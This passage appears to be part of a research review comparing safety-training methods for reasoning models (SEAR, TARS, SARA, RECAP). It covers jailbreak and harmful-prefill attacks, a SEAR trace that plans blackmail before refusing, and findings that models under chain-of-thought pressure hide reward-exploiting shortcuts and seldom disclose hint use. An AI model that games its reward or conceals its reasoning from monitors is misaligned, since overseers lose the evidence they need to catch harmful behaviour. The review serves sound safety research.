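The experiment shows that traces and answers usually agree, but not that the reasoning has no effect. All the prompts were harmful, so deciding quickly to refuse was normally correct. Changing the reasoning can change the answer. When Zhou and colleagues started the traces of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model with harmful text, the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 99 to 88 per cent.

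Kim and Kumar's proposed remedy is to have the model explore the harmful interpretation of a prompt before answering. They expect this to help it tell requests that really are harmful from those that only look it. Their method, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), therefore rewards harmful content in the trace, which SARA penalises. For a harmful prompt, the two rewards are

$$r_h=\min\big(\max_i s_i(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_s=1-\max_i s_i(y)$$

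where z is the trace, y is the answer and s<sub>i</sub> are the Moderation API's category scores, as in TARS. The cap of 0.3 means that the trace earns nothing extra for being more harmful than that. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a preference model's score and a refusal check by GPT-5-mini.

### Why one reward for all tokens failed

Kim and Kumar started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model from TARS's supervised stage and trained it with GRPO on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They first gave every token of a rollout the sum r<sub>h</sub> + r<sub>s</sub>. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, and from then on the trace reward dominated training. The reasoning grew more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. The cap didn't stop this, because it removes the reward for further harm without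 penalising it.

They then left out rollouts whose answers already had the maximum safety score. This time the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted. In the starting model, safe answers usually follow safe reasoning, so training on the remaining rollouts improved both.

The sum also does not show which part of a rollout did well. Suppose a group has only two rollouts. One explores the harmful interpretation and then gives a partly harmful answer, so it scores 0.3 for the trace and 0.6 for the answer. The other explores nothing and answers more safely, scoring 0 and 0.9. Both total 0.9, so both advantages are zero.

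The version that worked normalises the reasoning and answer rewards separately within the group and applies each only to its own tokens. In the example, the first rollout's reasoning tokens get an advantage of +1 and its answer tokens get −1, while the second rollout gets the reverse. Training also skips rollouts whose answer advantage is zero. With these changes, the reasoning traces became more harmful without getting out of control, and the answers stayed safe.

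However, on a harmful prompt, the trace is rewarded for containing harmful content, whether or not exploring that content leads to a better answer. The Moderation API also classifies traces poorly, at least against Yun and colleagues' labels.

### SEAR compared with TARS

Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs to make the final SEAR model, and did the same for the models trained with other rewards. They measured resistance to the PAIR and GCG attacks on HarmBench, and compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from three benchmarks. The combined score below is the quadratic mean of resistance and compliance. The last two columns show how safe the answers are when another model, altered so that it seldom refuses, has written the first few sentences of the reasoning trace.

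| Model | Combined score | Answer safety after harmful start, ClearHarm | Answer safety after harmful start, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Summed reward, 1.5B | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Answer-only reward, 1.5B | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| TARS, 7B | 0.909 | not reported | not reported |

The answer-only model is Kim and Kumar's reproduction of the TARS approach. SEAR scored higher than both this model and the original 7-billion-parameter TARS model. Kim and Kumar also report that SEAR refused fewer harmless requests than the larger TARS model.

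These margins are small, and the quadratic mean makes them harder to interpret because it favours unbalanced results. A model that scores 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for compliance gets 0.906, while one that scores 0.9 for both gets 0.900. Despite its problems in training, the summed reward achieved about half of SEAR's gain over the answer-only reward and came within 0.02 of SEAR on the harmful-start test. The Moderation API both scored that test and supplied the training reward, so an independent judge might find a different gap.

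SEAR and SARA train the reasoning in opposite directions, yet both made models more robust in some way when an attacker wrote the start of the trace. Both give the policy practice at reaching a safe answer after harmful reasoning. RECAP gives the same practice but rewards only the answer, and 99.4 per cent of its answers were safe under Zhou and colleagues' attack. Supplying harmful openings during training might therefore give much of SEAR's robustness without teaching the model to write them, but neither paper compares SEAR with RECAP.

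### The objection to training harmful reasoning

In Kim and Kumar's example of a SEAR trace, a user asks for help with blackmail. The model works through how to obtain explicit images and what to demand from the victim before it refuses. Anyone who runs an open model can read this reasoning, or stop the model before the refusal.

Kim and Kumar acknowledge in their ethics statement that the reasoning could be harmful, and present the work as research. In the example, the user's prompt had already supplied most of the steps, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model can add little expertise. A larger model trained the same way could fill in details that the user lacked. SEAR would also make monitoring harder, because a monitor that looks for harmful plans in traces would flag many of the model's correct refusals.

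### When a model stops mentioning what it does

Penalising harmful reasoning carries a different risk. The model may learn to stop mentioning a behaviour in its trace while continuing it, which makes the behaviour harder for developers to catch. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from 2025, tested this by including a monitor's judgement of the agents' reasoning in their training reward. With light training, the agents became more capable and better behaved. With too much training, they hid their intentions and still exploited the reward at a significant rate.

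Google found a similar effect when it used one of its existing training runs to estimate what happens if training acts directly on a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Talk of shortcuts that exploit the reward fell by 61 per cent in the reasoning, but signs of them in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

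In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although the comparison run was small and wasn't part of training any production model.

The run concerned shortcuts on tasks, where the incentives differ from those in safety training. A shortcut that the model didn't mention could still earn the reward for completing the task. In safety training, a harmful answer normally loses reward whatever the trace contains, so the policy gains less by hiding its reasoning. The exception is an answer that the scorer wrongly passes, such as one that refuses and then helps. If the project also penalises harmful reasoning, the policy loses reward for openly planning such an answer but can avoid that penalty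 by leaving the plan out of the trace. Developers would then lose the evidence in the trace for the harmful answers that the scorer had already missed.

Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that models will disclose what influenced their answers, either. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints that helped them exploit the reward, but the models mentioned using the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

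### Evidence from safety training of open models

It is difficult to establish whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that developers mostly need something more modest, a trace that lets them predict particular aspects of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, earlier findings are inconsistent even on how reinforcement learning affects a trace's usefulness for such predictions.

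Yun and colleagues trained three open reasoning models to write safer traces, using a form of DPO instead of GRPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the safety of the trace and the answer separately, and the lower of the two became the score for the whole response. Both the traces and the answers became safer, and the models kept their general reasoning performance. These results don't show whether the traces became less open about what the models were doing.

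When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only recognition of harm, 87.4 per cent of answers to prompts without an attack were safe, compared with 98.8 per cent under the answer-only reward. Reasoning traces and answers also disagreed more often. Some models may thus learn to write the rewarded sentence without acting on it.

Checking for consistency is also a poor test of disclosure. Zhou and colleagues count a trace as safe if even one sentence recognises the harm and turns towards refusal, so SEAR's blackmail trace would probably count as consistent with its answer. A trace that left out the real reason for its answer could pass too.

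A more direct test would adapt Google's comparison to safety training. Researchers could plant a flaw in the answer scorer, such as giving full reward to any answer that contains a certain phrase. They would then train two copies of an open reasoning model on the same prompts, scoring one on its answers alone and also penalizing the other for harmful or suspicious reasoning. They would measure how often each copy exploited the flaw and how often its reasoning trace mentioned doing so.
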